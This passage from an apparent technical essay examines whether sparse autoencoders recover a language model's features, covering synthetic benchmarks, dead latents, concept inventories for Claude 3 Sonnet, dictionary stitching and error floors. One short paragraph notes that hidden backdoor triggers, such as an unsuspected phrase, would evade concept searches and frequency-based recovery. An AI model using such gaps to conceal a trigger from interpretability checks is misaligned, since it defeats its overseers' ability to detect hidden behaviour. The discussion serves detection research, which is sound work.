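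For example, suppose there are two perpendicular features and two latents, only one of which may fire at a time. One latent responds to both features and returns their average, and the other is dead. The loss is half what it would be with no reconstruction, but its gradient is zero. Neither feature has its own latent even though one latent is unused, so a dead latent does not show that the autoencoder has found every feature. Tang and colleagues improve recovery by fixing some latents to feature directions, which must be known in advance.

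Other errors would remain even with unlimited data and perfect training. A 2026 workshop paper, *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction*, derives merging and splitting from the objective averaged over the whole distribution. It measures how much of the residual projects onto a candidate direction above the sparsity threshold.

A small calculation shows how merging two features into one latent can lower the loss. With the penalty $\lambda z_j$ from the standard loss, a latent lowers the loss on a token by the square of the amount by which the activation's component along its direction exceeds $\lambda/2$. Suppose two perpendicular features each have strength 1 and are equally common, and $\lambda/2$ is 0.5. A single latent then lowers the loss more by pointing halfway between the features than by pointing along either one, if they coincide on more than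 about 22% of each one's occurrences. The objective therefore favours the mixture at first, although a second latent might correct this.

The workshop paper attributes absorption, the failure in Karvonen and colleagues' example of words that start with S, to the order in which latents form. If a latent for the word "snake" also contains the direction for words that start with S, little of that direction remains in the residual once the latent fires on "snake", so firing the general latent too barely improves the reconstruction. The paper also distinguishes finding a feature's direction from finding when the feature is active. Neither guarantees the other in general, but they coincide under certain conditions, such as when events with a single active feature dominate.

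Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, attribute the ambiguity to an objective that describes activations at one layer without using the computations that produce them or act on them later. They prove that the eigenvalues of a linear description of how activations change from layer to layer can be estimated from $M$ samples with an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{M}$. But these eigenvalues are not a list of concepts, and Dhor and Chen say that the identifiable object and the legible object are not the same.

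### The geometry that each design assumes

The choice of activation function also limits what an autoencoder can find. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) examines the region of activation space in which each latent can fire. In ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders, this region is a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary), so a latent can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. TopK autoencoders keep only the k largest latent activations for each token, which lets them separate concepts by angle. But k is the same for every token, whether its concepts need one dimension or several.

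Suppose a model uses one direction for three concepts and tells them apart by strength, at levels 1, 2 and 3. No half-space contains level 2 without also containing level 1 or level 3, so a single ReLU latent cannot isolate the middle concept. A dictionary could then include every direction the model uses and still have no latent for one of the model's concepts. Hindupur and colleagues argue that different dictionary designs are not interchangeable because they find different concepts. They argue from the shape and dimension of concepts and assume nothing about how often each one occurs.

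### Why no theorem covers a feature that never occurs

None of these guarantees covers a feature that never appears in the data. In the model $X = HV$, such a feature has a column of zeros in $H$, so replacing its direction with any other leaves $X$ unchanged. The feature's direction is therefore not uniquely determined, and no proof could extend the guarantees to it.

The proofs don't cover features that never occur in the data, because they rely on each feature's occurrences. Garfinkle and Hillar locate a feature where the subspaces of different supports meet, but an unseen feature belongs to no support. Their theorem requires every feature to appear in the same number of supports, with many samples on each. In the proof by Chen and colleagues, the term that turns a latent towards $v_i$ is a sum over the tokens on which $v_i$ fires, so it is zero if there are none. Their claim to recover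 "all" features refers to the smallest set that generates the sampled data. The loss that Tang and colleagues derive gives a weight of $M_i = 0$ to an unseen feature, and also to a feature that occurs but never fires alone. Cui and colleagues exclude unseen features by assuming that all features have the same probability of firing.

A theorem could cover an unseen feature only by assuming something that links it to the features that do occur. For instance, if you knew that the days of the week lay at equal intervals around a circle, you could work out the position of the seventh from the other six. Chen and colleagues assume instead that each feature direction is drawn independently, so knowing all the others exactly would provide no information about the missing one.

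## Experiments in which the true features are known

The theorems cover idealised data and, in some cases, simplified algorithms. Experiments can test the autoencoders that people really train, as long as the true features are known. Researchers usually ensure this by inventing the features. They choose a list of directions, add up a few of them at random to make each activation, and train an autoencoder on these activations alone. They then compare its decoder directions with the list.

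In an earlier attempt, from 2024, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues tested dictionaries on real networks that model chess and Othello games. Facts about the board are known in these games, such as whether there is a knight on f3, but a model may represent the board in some other way, or represent things that are not on it.

### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features. The features fired independently, about 20 at a time, with strengths close to 1. Each autoencoder had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the number of true features and the approximate number active at once. Nobody can ensure such a match for a language model. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some decoder direction was above 0.8. Every feature belonged to the sampled distribution, so each one an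 autoencoder missed was a failure of sample completeness.

In one version of the test, all features were equally common. A JumpReLU autoencoder and a BatchTopK autoencoder, which keeps the largest latents across a whole batch of activations, each reached an explained variance of 0.67 but recovered 3 of the 3,200 features. A Matryoshka autoencoder, which must also reconstruct the activation from the first part of its dictionary alone, recovered one. The simpler TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the features.

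An explained variance of 0.67 sounds respectable, but random directions would come close to it here. Take 3,200 directions that have nothing to do with the features, and let the encoder fire the 20 that are most similar to the activation. Their cosine similarities with it would average about 0.27. Each of the 20 vectors leans slightly towards the activation, so these components add up while the rest mostly cancels. If $S$ is the sum of the squared similarities, about 1.5 in this case, the best scaling explains a share of roughly

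$$\frac{S}{S+1} = \frac{1.5}{2.5} = 0.6 .$$

With the true features, the same simple encoder would score only about 0.7, because it would often activate the wrong ones. A score of 0.67 is therefore weak evidence in this setting, although a better encoder could widen the gap between the two scores.

In the other version, frequencies varied by a factor of about 20,000, which is closer to what people see in real dictionaries. Explained variance rose to 0.71 for both BatchTopK and JumpReLU. BatchTopK recovered 297 features (9%) and JumpReLU 225 (7%), almost all of them among the most frequent. TopK again recovered the most, but only 43%.

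A dictionary can miss many features and lose little explained variance because some features fire far more often than others. Under the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9% of features account for about 60% of all firings, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. The rarest half account for less than 1%, so a dictionary could lack 1,600 of the 3,200 features and still explain 99% of the variance.

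### The TopK exception

TopK's success with equal frequencies shows that a dictionary can both reconstruct activations well and recover the true features. The data clearly contained enough information to identify the features, so the data alone can't explain why the other designs failed. TopK and BatchTopK minimise the same squared error and use the same average number of latents, but TopK keeps exactly 20 on every activation, whereas BatchTopK may keep 15 on one and 25 on another. That flexibility should help, since the true number of active features also varied. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK's simpler rule makes training more stable.

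The uniqueness theorem does not apply to the designs that failed, because they left a third of the variance unexplained. TopK's success shows that training for sparse reconstruction can find the true features, but a score of 0.67 is not enough to determine whether it has.

### The wrong number of active latents

Korznikov and colleagues gave their autoencoders the correct L0. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that when L0 is incorrect, errors in the dictionary can improve the reconstruction.

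Suppose feature 1 fires with strength 1, and feature 2 fires alongside it, also with strength 1, on a share $q$ of those tokens. The two directions are perpendicular, and only one latent may fire. If its direction is exactly $f_1$, the reconstruction misses feature 2 whenever it fires, for an average squared error of $q$. If the latent instead adds $f_1 + q f_2$, the average error is

$$q(1-q)^2 + (1-q)q^2 = q(1-q).$$

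Mixing the features halves the error when $q = 0.5$. The mixed latent adds some of feature 2 even on tokens where feature 2 is absent.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a model with five features, of which two were active on average. They started an autoencoder at the exact solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, which moved it away from that solution. The latents for four of the features each gained a component of the fifth, positive if the two features tended to fire together and negative if they tended not to.

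In a larger test with 50 features, about 11 were active at a time. An autoencoder with an L0 of 11 learned all the features correctly. One with an L0 of 18 learned many of them, but in one with an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. The mixed dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, lower than the 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features under the same L0 limit. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained autoencoders explained more than twice as much variance as the true features.

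These results count against the standard way of comparing autoencoders, which is to plot reconstruction against L0 and prefer the design that reconstructs best at a given L0. Below the true L0, this method would favor dictionaries that mix features over a perfect dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that most dictionaries in common use have too low an L0. They base this on a statistic that measures how strongly decoder directions overlap with arbitrary activations. In their synthetic data, the statistic was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma-2-2B, the L0 chosen using this statistic coincided with the best performance on probing tasks, which is suggestive, but the true L0 of that model is unknown.

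Using the correct L0 is also not enough. The 50 features were perpendicular in a space of 100 dimensions, so there was no superposition. Korznikov and colleagues also matched L0 to its true value, but used 32 times as many features as dimensions, and three of their four designs failed.

### Whether synthetic data are harder or easier

Korznikov and colleagues argue that designs that fail with independent features are unlikely to do better with the more complicated dependencies of a real network. Their data are easier in several respects, since the features are exactly linear and independent of each other, and the autoencoder has the right number of latents.

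In another respect, the data are harder than a language model's activations, because the features overlap more. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.36 with its nearest neighbour. For a billion random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the figure is about 0.13. The overlap grows very slowly with the number of features and shrinks with the square root of the dimension.

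The number of simultaneously active features matters too. With 20 features of strength 1 active in 100 dimensions, the inner product of the activation with an inactive feature has a standard deviation of about 0.45. About 40 of 3,180 inactive features would have an inner product above 1 by chance, along with only about 10 of the 20 active ones. If 160 of 73,728 features were active in Gemma-2-2B, about 5 inactive features would have an inner product above 1, along with 80 active ones. It would take about 4 million features to make the ratio of inactive to active features above that threshold as high as in the synthetic data. Which setting is harder therefore depends on how many features Gemma-2-2B has, which nobody knows.

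In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tried to make synthetic data more realistic. Their standard model has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. Some features tend to fire together, and 10,880 belong to hierarchies in which a child feature can fire only when its parent does, as a feature for golden retrievers would fire only when the feature for dogs does. The overlap between neighbouring features is about 0.15. They recommend training autoencoders with only 4,096 latents because they assume that real dictionaries are also smaller than the number of features.

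No design came close to perfect recovery. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scored the latents' firing with F1, which is 1 if a latent fires exactly when its matching feature does and falls with every missed or false firing. The best design averaged about 0.88. Simple linear classifiers that had access to the correct answers averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained the information that the autoencoders missed.

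Matryoshka autoencoders recovered the true features best despite poor explained variance, while matching pursuit autoencoders had the best explained variance but poor recovery. Matching pursuit chooses latents one at a time, subtracting each latent's contribution before choosing the next, so it is very good at finding some combination that fits the activation. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, which increases the overlap between features, matching pursuit explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well. More overlap gives a flexible encoder more ways to reconstruct the same activation from the wrong directions.

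Korznikov and colleagues tested their own set of four designs on the same benchmark and got a different result. With 20 active latents, the designs ranked in the same order on explained variance and on average similarity to the true features. TopK was highest on both (0.90 and 0.64) and Matryoshka was lowest (0.77 and 0.31). The two teams used different settings for Matryoshka, including different sizes for the nested parts of its dictionary, which may explain why it came first in one study and last in the other. The relation between explained variance and recovery thus depends on which designs are compared and how they are trained.

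### Frozen autoencoders on real activations

Synthetic tests can't show what a dictionary for a real model has found. Korznikov and colleagues studied this indirectly by measuring how well autoencoders perform when their training is heavily restricted. They trained three restricted versions alongside normal ones. In the frozen-decoder version, the decoder keeps its random initial directions and only the encoder learns. In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder keeps its random initial weights and only the firing thresholds and the decoder learn. In the soft-frozen-decoder version, each decoder direction can change, but its cosine similarity with its starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.

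They compared the versions on four measures:

- explained variance;
- interpretability, for which one language model describes a latent from the passages that activate it and another uses the description to predict which of 100 passages do so;
- sparse probing, which tests whether one or a few latents are enough to classify a text by, say, its language or sentiment;
- causal editing, which swaps latent values between, for example, "Paris" and "Tokyo", and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan while its other beliefs about Paris stay the same.

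The table shows Korznikov and colleagues' results for BatchTopK autoencoders at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160. Guessing would score 0.5 on probing.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
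| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on interpretability and the trained one 0.90. So a dictionary whose directions all stay near their random starting points can explain 79% of the variance, have latents that a language model can describe, and support edits as well as a normal dictionary does. High scores on these measures are poor evidence that training has found the model's own directions.

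The claim that frozen autoencoders "match" trained ones is too strong, because no single frozen version matches the trained autoencoder on everything. The figure for probing comes from the frozen decoder, and the figure for editing comes from the soft-frozen one. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons across two designs, three layers and five frozen variants. The trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, in 21 on probing and in 20 on editing. The editing test also barely distinguishes the versions at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, where every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51.

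The frozen versions are also less random than they sound. Suppose a soft-frozen latent starts in a direction $r$ that is perpendicular to a true feature $f$. It may move to

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f ,$$

which satisfies the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any starting direction lying within 0.8 of a given feature is below $10^{-315}$, but that does not rule out partial alignment of this kind. The frozen decoder, meanwhile, has a fully trained encoder. Its latents could learn to fire on real features and then add meaningless directions, and both interpretability and probing depend only on when latents fire. Its best results also came from starting directions that shared the overall statistics of real activations.

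I think the comparison is more useful as a warning about the scores than as a measurement of what trained dictionaries contain. It also can't show that TopK's success on synthetic data was an artifact, which is what Korznikov and colleagues conclude from the competitive scores of frozen TopK versions on Gemma-2-2B. Those scores don't measure recovery, so a TopK autoencoder could recover many true features even if a frozen version scored about as well.

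### Do other benchmark scores track recovery?

Other benchmark scores might be more reliable than reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that Matryoshka autoencoders reconstruct poorly but do well on SAEBench, the benchmark suite from Karvonen and colleagues, while matching pursuit autoencoders reconstruct well but do poorly on SAEBench. This agrees with their synthetic results but does not validate each SAEBench score.

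In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 autoencoders of five designs on the SynthSAEBench data and built synthetic versions of three SAEBench tests. He compared each test's ranking of the autoencoders with their ranking by how well they recovered the true features, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. His main measure of recovery matches decoder directions one-to-one with true features and averages the cosine similarities of the pairs.

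Sparse probing tracked recovery reasonably well. On tasks that involved a single common feature, its correlation with recovery was between 0.49 and 0.76, depending on how many latents the classifier could use. But with 16 latents, accuracy was already above 99% for almost every autoencoder, so it could barely distinguish between them, even though their recovery ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Two other tests remove latents and measure the effect on a classifier. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether removing the latents for one class leaves similar classes alone. At the standard setting of 10 latents, its scores had a correlation of −0.03 with recovery. Spurious correlation removal checks whether removing latents can correct a biased classifier. Its scores had a correlation of 0.65 with recovery when 10 latents were removed and −0.64 when 500 were. Even with 10 latents, a perfect dictionary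 of the 4,096 most common features scored below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders.

Chanin could not test interpretability or causal editing against known features, because both need a real language model or real text. These are two of the four measures in the frozen comparison.

He also tested how well the scores distinguish similar autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, training four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each. Only 7 of 34 metrics showed differences between variants that clearly exceeded the random variation between runs, and 4 of those 7 measured reconstruction. Reconstruction scores are precise and repeatable, which may help explain why researchers keep relying on them, even though the matching pursuit results show that the wrong dictionary can score well.

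Even a score that tracked recovery perfectly in these tests would not measure completeness, because recovery is averaged over only as many pairs of latents and features as there are latents. The perfect dictionary in Chanin's test scores 1 on recovery even though it contains only 4,096 of the 16,384 features.

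## Inventories of real dictionaries: named concepts and dead latents

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers cannot calculate a recovery rate for a real dictionary. But they can list concepts that the model clearly represents and check whether the dictionary has a latent for each one. They can also count dead (unused) latents, since having many of them might suggest that the dictionary has run out of features to find.

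### Searching for named concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues made an inventory of this kind for their three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. For each concept, they followed three steps:

1. They gave the model a short prompt naming the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which latents fired on the last token.
2. They took the five latents that fired most strongly and had Claude 3 Sonnet write an explanation of what each one fires on.
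3. A human rater judged whether any explanation gave the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing about the latent.

The rater was fairly strict. An explanation that mentioned mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman would fail, while one that said "especially" Feynman would barely pass.

The clearest gap involved the boroughs of London. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of them and name tens of streets in many of them, but in their largest dictionary, which had 34 million latents, Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. They concluded that the model contains many more features than they had found.

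The 60% is a share of concepts, not a recovery rate. A model can contain information about a borough without a feature dedicated to it. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City. A reconstruction can therefore contain information about a concept that has no latent of its own, and the model itself may represent some boroughs through such combinations.

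The procedure can also miscount by missing a latent that ranks sixth in strength or has too vague an explanation. Conversely, it accepts a latent that fires on one prompt, even if that latent fails to fire on other mentions of the same concept, like the latent for words that start with S in Karvonen and colleagues' example. Still, larger dictionaries had latents for more of the concepts, which would be less expected if the model simply had no features for the missing ones.

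### How common a concept must be

The gaps followed a pattern. Chemical elements that the training text mentioned often almost always had latents, while those it mentioned rarely or never did not. Templeton and colleagues measured this for elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They chose concepts that one word names without much ambiguity, and estimated each concept's frequency by searching a proxy for the training text for that word. (The search had some false positives, since "lead" is also a verb.)

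In each dictionary, a concept was more than 50% likely to have a latent once its frequency passed a threshold slightly below $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of alive latents. The table gives these numbers, with dead latents counted over 10 million tokens.

| Latents | Dead | Alive ($N$) | Frequency $1/N$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | once in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | once in 2.7 million tokens |
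| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | once in 12 million tokens |

When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by $N$, the curves for the three dictionaries roughly coincided. They extrapolated from this to rarer concepts. If a concept occurs once in a billion tokens, then

$$\frac{1}{N} \approx 10^{-9} \quad\Rightarrow\quad N \approx 10^{9},$$

so a dictionary would need about a billion alive latents before it was likely to have one for that concept. This is about 85 times as many as the largest dictionary had. If 65% of the latents were again dead, the total would be almost 3 billion.

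Templeton and colleagues speculate that the pattern is connected to Zipf's law, under which the $r$-th most common item has a frequency of about $C/r$ for some constant $C$. If the alive latents correspond to the $N$ most common features, the rarest of these has a frequency of $C/N$. This agrees with the measured threshold if $C$ is a little below 1.

A steeper distribution would give a different extrapolation. In Michaud and colleagues' simulation, frequencies fell as $r^{-1.5}$. If real concept frequencies did the same, the threshold would fall as $N^{-1.5}$, and a once-in-a-billion concept would need only about 230 million alive latents. But the threshold would then have fallen by a factor of about 39 between the smallest and largest Claude dictionaries, rather than the factor of about 11 that $1/N$ predicts, and the rescaled curves would not have coincided. The data therefore favour $1/N$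 between 1 million and 12 million alive latents. The extrapolation assumes that this scaling holds for another factor of 85.

If features as well as named concepts follow Zipf's law, rare features matter more to the reconstruction than they did in the simulation. With a billion features of equal strength, those after the 12 millionth most common would carry about a fifth of the variance, whereas in the simulation all features after the first million carried less than 0.08%.

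Reaching a billion alive latents would take far more compute. If training must show the autoencoder each feature a fixed number of times, the amount of text grows in proportion to $N$. Training compute grows with the number of latents multiplied by the amount of text, so it would rise by a factor of roughly $85^2$, or about 7,000. Gao and colleagues found that the number of training tokens needed for GPT-4 grew more slowly, as the number of latents to the power 0.65. At that rate, 85 times as many latents would need only about 18 times as much text. But they note that this trend must break at some point, because the number of tokens each latent can learn from would approach zero.

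Templeton and colleagues think it quite likely that Claude 3 Sonnet has orders of magnitude more features than they found. They have no estimate of the total and say they would not know how to tell if they had found them all. They expect that finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take much more computation than training the model did.

It is also unclear whether the frequency that matters is a concept's frequency in the dictionaries' training text or in the text Anthropic used to train Claude 3 Sonnet. The two texts were very similar, so a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other. A rare concept may lack a latent because the autoencoder was trained on too few examples of it, or because the model never formed a distinct feature for it. Training the dictionary on more text about the concept would help only in the first case. Researchers could try to distinguish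 the two cases by training a second dictionary on text with very different concept frequencies.

### Concepts that nobody listed

An inventory covers only the concepts that someone thought to list. Cities and chemical elements are easy to list because they have names. A language model may also use features that correspond to no English word, and a search for named concepts would not test for them.

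Gao and colleagues used a different list of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying a text's sentiment or language. For each task, they tested every latent on its own as a classifier and kept the best result. In dictionaries for GPT-2, results generally improved with the number of latents. This method needs no written explanations or human raters, but Gao and colleagues say its major limitation is that it relies on strong assumptions about what kinds of features are natural.

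The problem is worst for hidden triggers. Someone would put "violet ledger at low tide" on the list of concepts to search for only if they already suspected that phrase. The frequency law doesn't help either, because a feature that never occurs in the training text has a frequency of zero, which is below $1/N$ for a dictionary of any size.

### Why latents are dead

Counting dead latents doesn't require a list of concepts, but the count is a poor guide to completeness. In the smallest Claude dictionary, 2% of the latents were dead, compared with 65% in the largest, yet the largest had latents for many more concepts. A dictionary with ten latents, one for each of the ten most common features, would have no dead latents but would miss almost all the features.

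A latent can be dead for several unrelated reasons. One is a failure of training. In a ReLU autoencoder, if a latent's input to the ReLU is negative on every activation, its output and gradient are both zero. Training then can't update the latent, even if there are still features for it to represent.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. To reduce this, they initialized each latent's encoder weights in the same direction as its decoder weights and added a loss term that trains dead latents to model the reconstruction error. With these changes, only 7% of the 16 million latents in their GPT-4 dictionary were dead, so even a large dictionary can have a small share of dead latents.

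Latents can also be dead because the dictionary has more than it needs. If a model had 3,200 features and a dictionary had 10,000 latents, a perfect dictionary could leave 6,800 of them unused. This explanation is unlikely for the largest Claude dictionary. It had about 22 million dead latents, yet the search found no latent for about 40% of London's boroughs.

Finally, a latent may be correct but represent something rare. If it fires on a share $p$ of tokens, the chance that it never fires in $T$ independent tokens is

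$$(1-p)^T \approx e^{-pT}.$$

A correct latent that fires once in a billion tokens therefore has a 99% chance of counting as dead in the usual test. Reducing the chance of this mistake to 5% would take about 3 billion tokens, 300 times the usual number.

The mistake also affects latents that fire much more often. A latent that fires once in 12 million tokens, close to the threshold for the largest Claude dictionary, has about a 43% chance of counting as dead if its firings are independent. In real text, a latent often fires on several tokens in the same passage, so the true chance may be quite different. Still, the number of alive latents in the frequency law depends partly on the length of the test.

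The inventory can't show how many of the 22 million dead latents are correct but rare. Suppose there are a billion rare features and each of the 22 million dead latents represents a different one. The latents would cover about 2% of the rare features, so a search for 100 rare concepts would find latents for about two of them. A dictionary with no latents for rare concepts would give nearly the same result.

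Reducing the number of dead latents may even make rare features harder to find. Gao and colleagues' extra loss term applies to any latent that has not fired for about 10 million tokens. The term would therefore train a correct latent for a rarer feature to reconstruct whatever else is in the residual, which could pull the latent away from its feature. Gao and colleagues describe one firing per 10 million tokens as "in some sense the minimum density", but the extra term has a small weight, so rarer latents may survive.

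### Feature starvation

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) argue in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* that dead latents are mainly a problem of geometry. When decoder directions overlap strongly, a small change in the activation can greatly change which combination of latents is best. A single-layer encoder has difficulty approximating such an unstable mapping from activations to latents, and many latents never fire. The researchers call this feature starvation.

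One experiment used 1,024 known directions in 256 dimensions, with 16 active at a time. Every autoencoder design worked reasonably well when the directions were independent. But 97.7% of the latents in a TopK autoencoder died when the directions shared a large component that raised the expected cosine similarity between any two to 0.9.

The proposed design, the adaptive elastic net, adds a penalty on the squared strength of each latent, which makes the best combination more stable. It also sets each latent's sparsity penalty according to how active that latent has been. In the same test, 40.9% of its latents were dead, and it explained slightly more variance than TopK (0.51 compared with 0.47).

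On Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the new design reduced dead latents but explained much less variance. Each dictionary had 131,072 latents.

| Design | L0 | Dead latents | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 88.0% | 0.51 |
| Adaptive elastic net | 35 | 55.4% | 0.20 |
| TopK | 128 | 80.3% | 0.66 |
| Adaptive elastic net | 126 | 39.3% | 0.47 |

At the lower L0, the adaptive elastic net had almost four times as many alive latents as TopK but less than half the explained variance. Neither measure is enough to tell which dictionary contains more of the model's features. Some alive latents in the TopK dictionaries were near-duplicates, with cosine similarities of up to 1.000, so the number of alive latents can overstate how many different directions a dictionary has.

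Chaudhry and colleagues trained every autoencoder without an auxiliary loss or any other method for reviving dead latents. This makes the comparison cleaner but puts TopK at a disadvantage, since Gao and colleagues trained it with such a loss. The lack of a revival method probably explains much of why 80% or more of the latents are dead here, compared with 7% in the GPT-4 dictionary.

The adaptive penalty could also make the design worse at finding rare features. Under Chaudhry and colleagues' formula, a latent whose average activation is 1% of the level of the most active latents receives ten times the standard sparsity penalty. A latent for a feature that is as strong as the common ones but 100 times rarer would fall into this group. The weakest feature that can earn a latent would then have to be ten times stronger than under the standard penalty. (In one passage, Chaudhry and colleagues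 attribute the lower number of dead latents to heavier penalties on highly active latents. The formula does the opposite, although the squared penalty does weigh most on large activations.)

They acknowledge that training failure does not fully explain the dead latents. On Llama, 39% to 55% of latents are still dead, which they suggest may be because training is too short to activate highly specialised latents in a very large dictionary. A better training objective alone cannot remove this sampling limit.

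### What larger dictionaries add

Comparing dictionaries of different sizes shows more directly whether the smaller one is missing something. The smallest Claude dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, while the largest had eleven more specific ones, a pattern called feature splitting. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake latents near their San Francisco latents, but Templeton and colleagues found nothing related among the nearest latents in the smallest dictionary.

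In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask developed a way to test whether a latent from a larger dictionary carries information that a smaller one misses. They add the latent's contribution to the smaller dictionary's reconstruction and check whether the error falls. If the smaller dictionary already reconstructs the same information, adding it again overshoots and the error rises.

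A simple case shows where the change occurs. Suppose a feature $f$ fires alone with strength $a$, and the only latent in the smaller dictionary that responds has a direction $d$ with cosine similarity $c$ to $f$. Its best strength is $ca$, which leaves a squared error of $(1-c^2)a^2$. Now add a latent from the larger dictionary that reconstructs the feature perfectly. The total is $af + ca\,d$, so the error becomes $c^2a^2$. This is lower than before only if

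$$c^2 < \tfrac12, \qquad \text{or} \qquad c < 0.71 .$$

Bussmann and Leask found a similar threshold in practice when they compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents for GPT-2. They set the dividing line at a cosine similarity of 0.7, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. In the larger dictionary, 657 latents had no match above 0.7 in the smaller one. Adding these latents one at a time lowered the error in 628 cases. Of the 879 latents that had a match, 598 raised the error when added.

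One of the unmatched latents fires on the phrase "make sure". Its nearest neighbour in the smaller dictionary, with a cosine similarity of 0.35, fires on words such as "suggest" and "note". The smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher on text where the "make sure" latent fires than on other text, compared with 0.29 higher for the larger dictionary.

Adding all 657 unmatched latents to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%. Switching to the larger dictionary reduced the error by 18%, so these latents account for roughly half of the improvement. The smaller dictionary recovered 91.5% of the model's loss, measured against replacing the activations with zeros, but it lacked hundreds of useful latents that a dictionary only twice its size contained.

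Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, repeated the test on two dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B and again found latents that the smaller one lacked. The threshold was about 0.4, which would make sense if the smaller dictionary typically used about three latents to approximate a missing one. With three perpendicular latents, the condition in the simple case becomes $3c^2 < \tfrac12$, or $c < 0.41$. Leask and colleagues also compared GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size and found matches for 94% of latents, so random variation between training runs can explain only a small part of the difference between sizes.

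However, a new latent does not always represent a new feature. Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger dictionary might have nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one for the same square. This makes the representation sparser, but the nine latents contain no information that the six lacked, and "blue" no longer has its own latent.

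A second, smaller autoencoder, trained on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents, split the latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. It used an average of four parts per latent and explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The remaining 45% may include something specific to Einstein, so the result does not prove that the latent is only a combination of other features.

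A test based on direction alone can also misclassify latents that combine concepts. A latent that combined three perpendicular concepts equally would have a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with each, so it would count as unmatched even if the smaller dictionary already had all three. Adding such a latent would usually raise the error, but only 29 of the 657 unmatched latents in the GPT-2 comparison raised it. Most of the others therefore added information that the smaller dictionary had missed.

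These combinations also complicate the search for named concepts. A latent for a rare concept may just combine common features, so a dictionary without it might not be missing any feature. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of basic features, and they recommend choosing a size to suit the task. They studied only two fairly small models, and none of their dictionaries was close in size to those for Claude 3 Sonnet.

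Stitching also finds only the gaps that another dictionary fills. The largest GPT-2 dictionary in the study had 98,304 latents, and there was no larger one to test it against. The researchers trained all eight GPT-2 dictionaries on 300 million tokens from the same collection of web text, so training would not have led any of them to form a latent for a feature that this text never activated.

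## What the unexplained variance contains

Every imperfect dictionary leaves a residual, which can be examined without the second dictionary that stitching requires or the list that a search for named concepts requires. Part of the residual does not shrink as dictionaries grow, so it seems to contain something other than features that have no latent. If so, the residual's variance does not directly measure how much the dictionary is missing.

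### The error floor

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the errors of TopK autoencoders of many sizes on GPT-4. With $N$ latents, $k$ of them active on each token, the formula is

$$\mathrm{FVU} \approx 0.61\,k^{0.26}\,N^{-(0.017 + 0.042 \ln k)} + 0.27\,k^{-0.085} .$$

The first term falls towards zero as $N$ grows, but the second does not depend on $N$, so it sets a floor on the FVU that adding latents cannot lower. For $k = 128$ this floor is about 0.18. The formula gives an FVU of about 0.23 for a dictionary of 16 million latents, so the floor accounts for about three quarters of its error. Halving the remaining 0.05 would take about 23 times as many latents.

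Gao and colleagues were initially unsure why there should be a floor. They suggest that activations may contain structure other than sparse features, with unstructured noise as the extreme case. Noise has no recurring directions for a latent to learn, so a larger dictionary would barely reduce the error it causes.

The limit on active latents could also contribute to the unexplained variance. If a token has more than $k$ active features, even a complete dictionary must leave some of them out. But raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowers the floor only from 0.20 to 0.18, so the limit is unlikely to be the main cause unless each token has many weak features.

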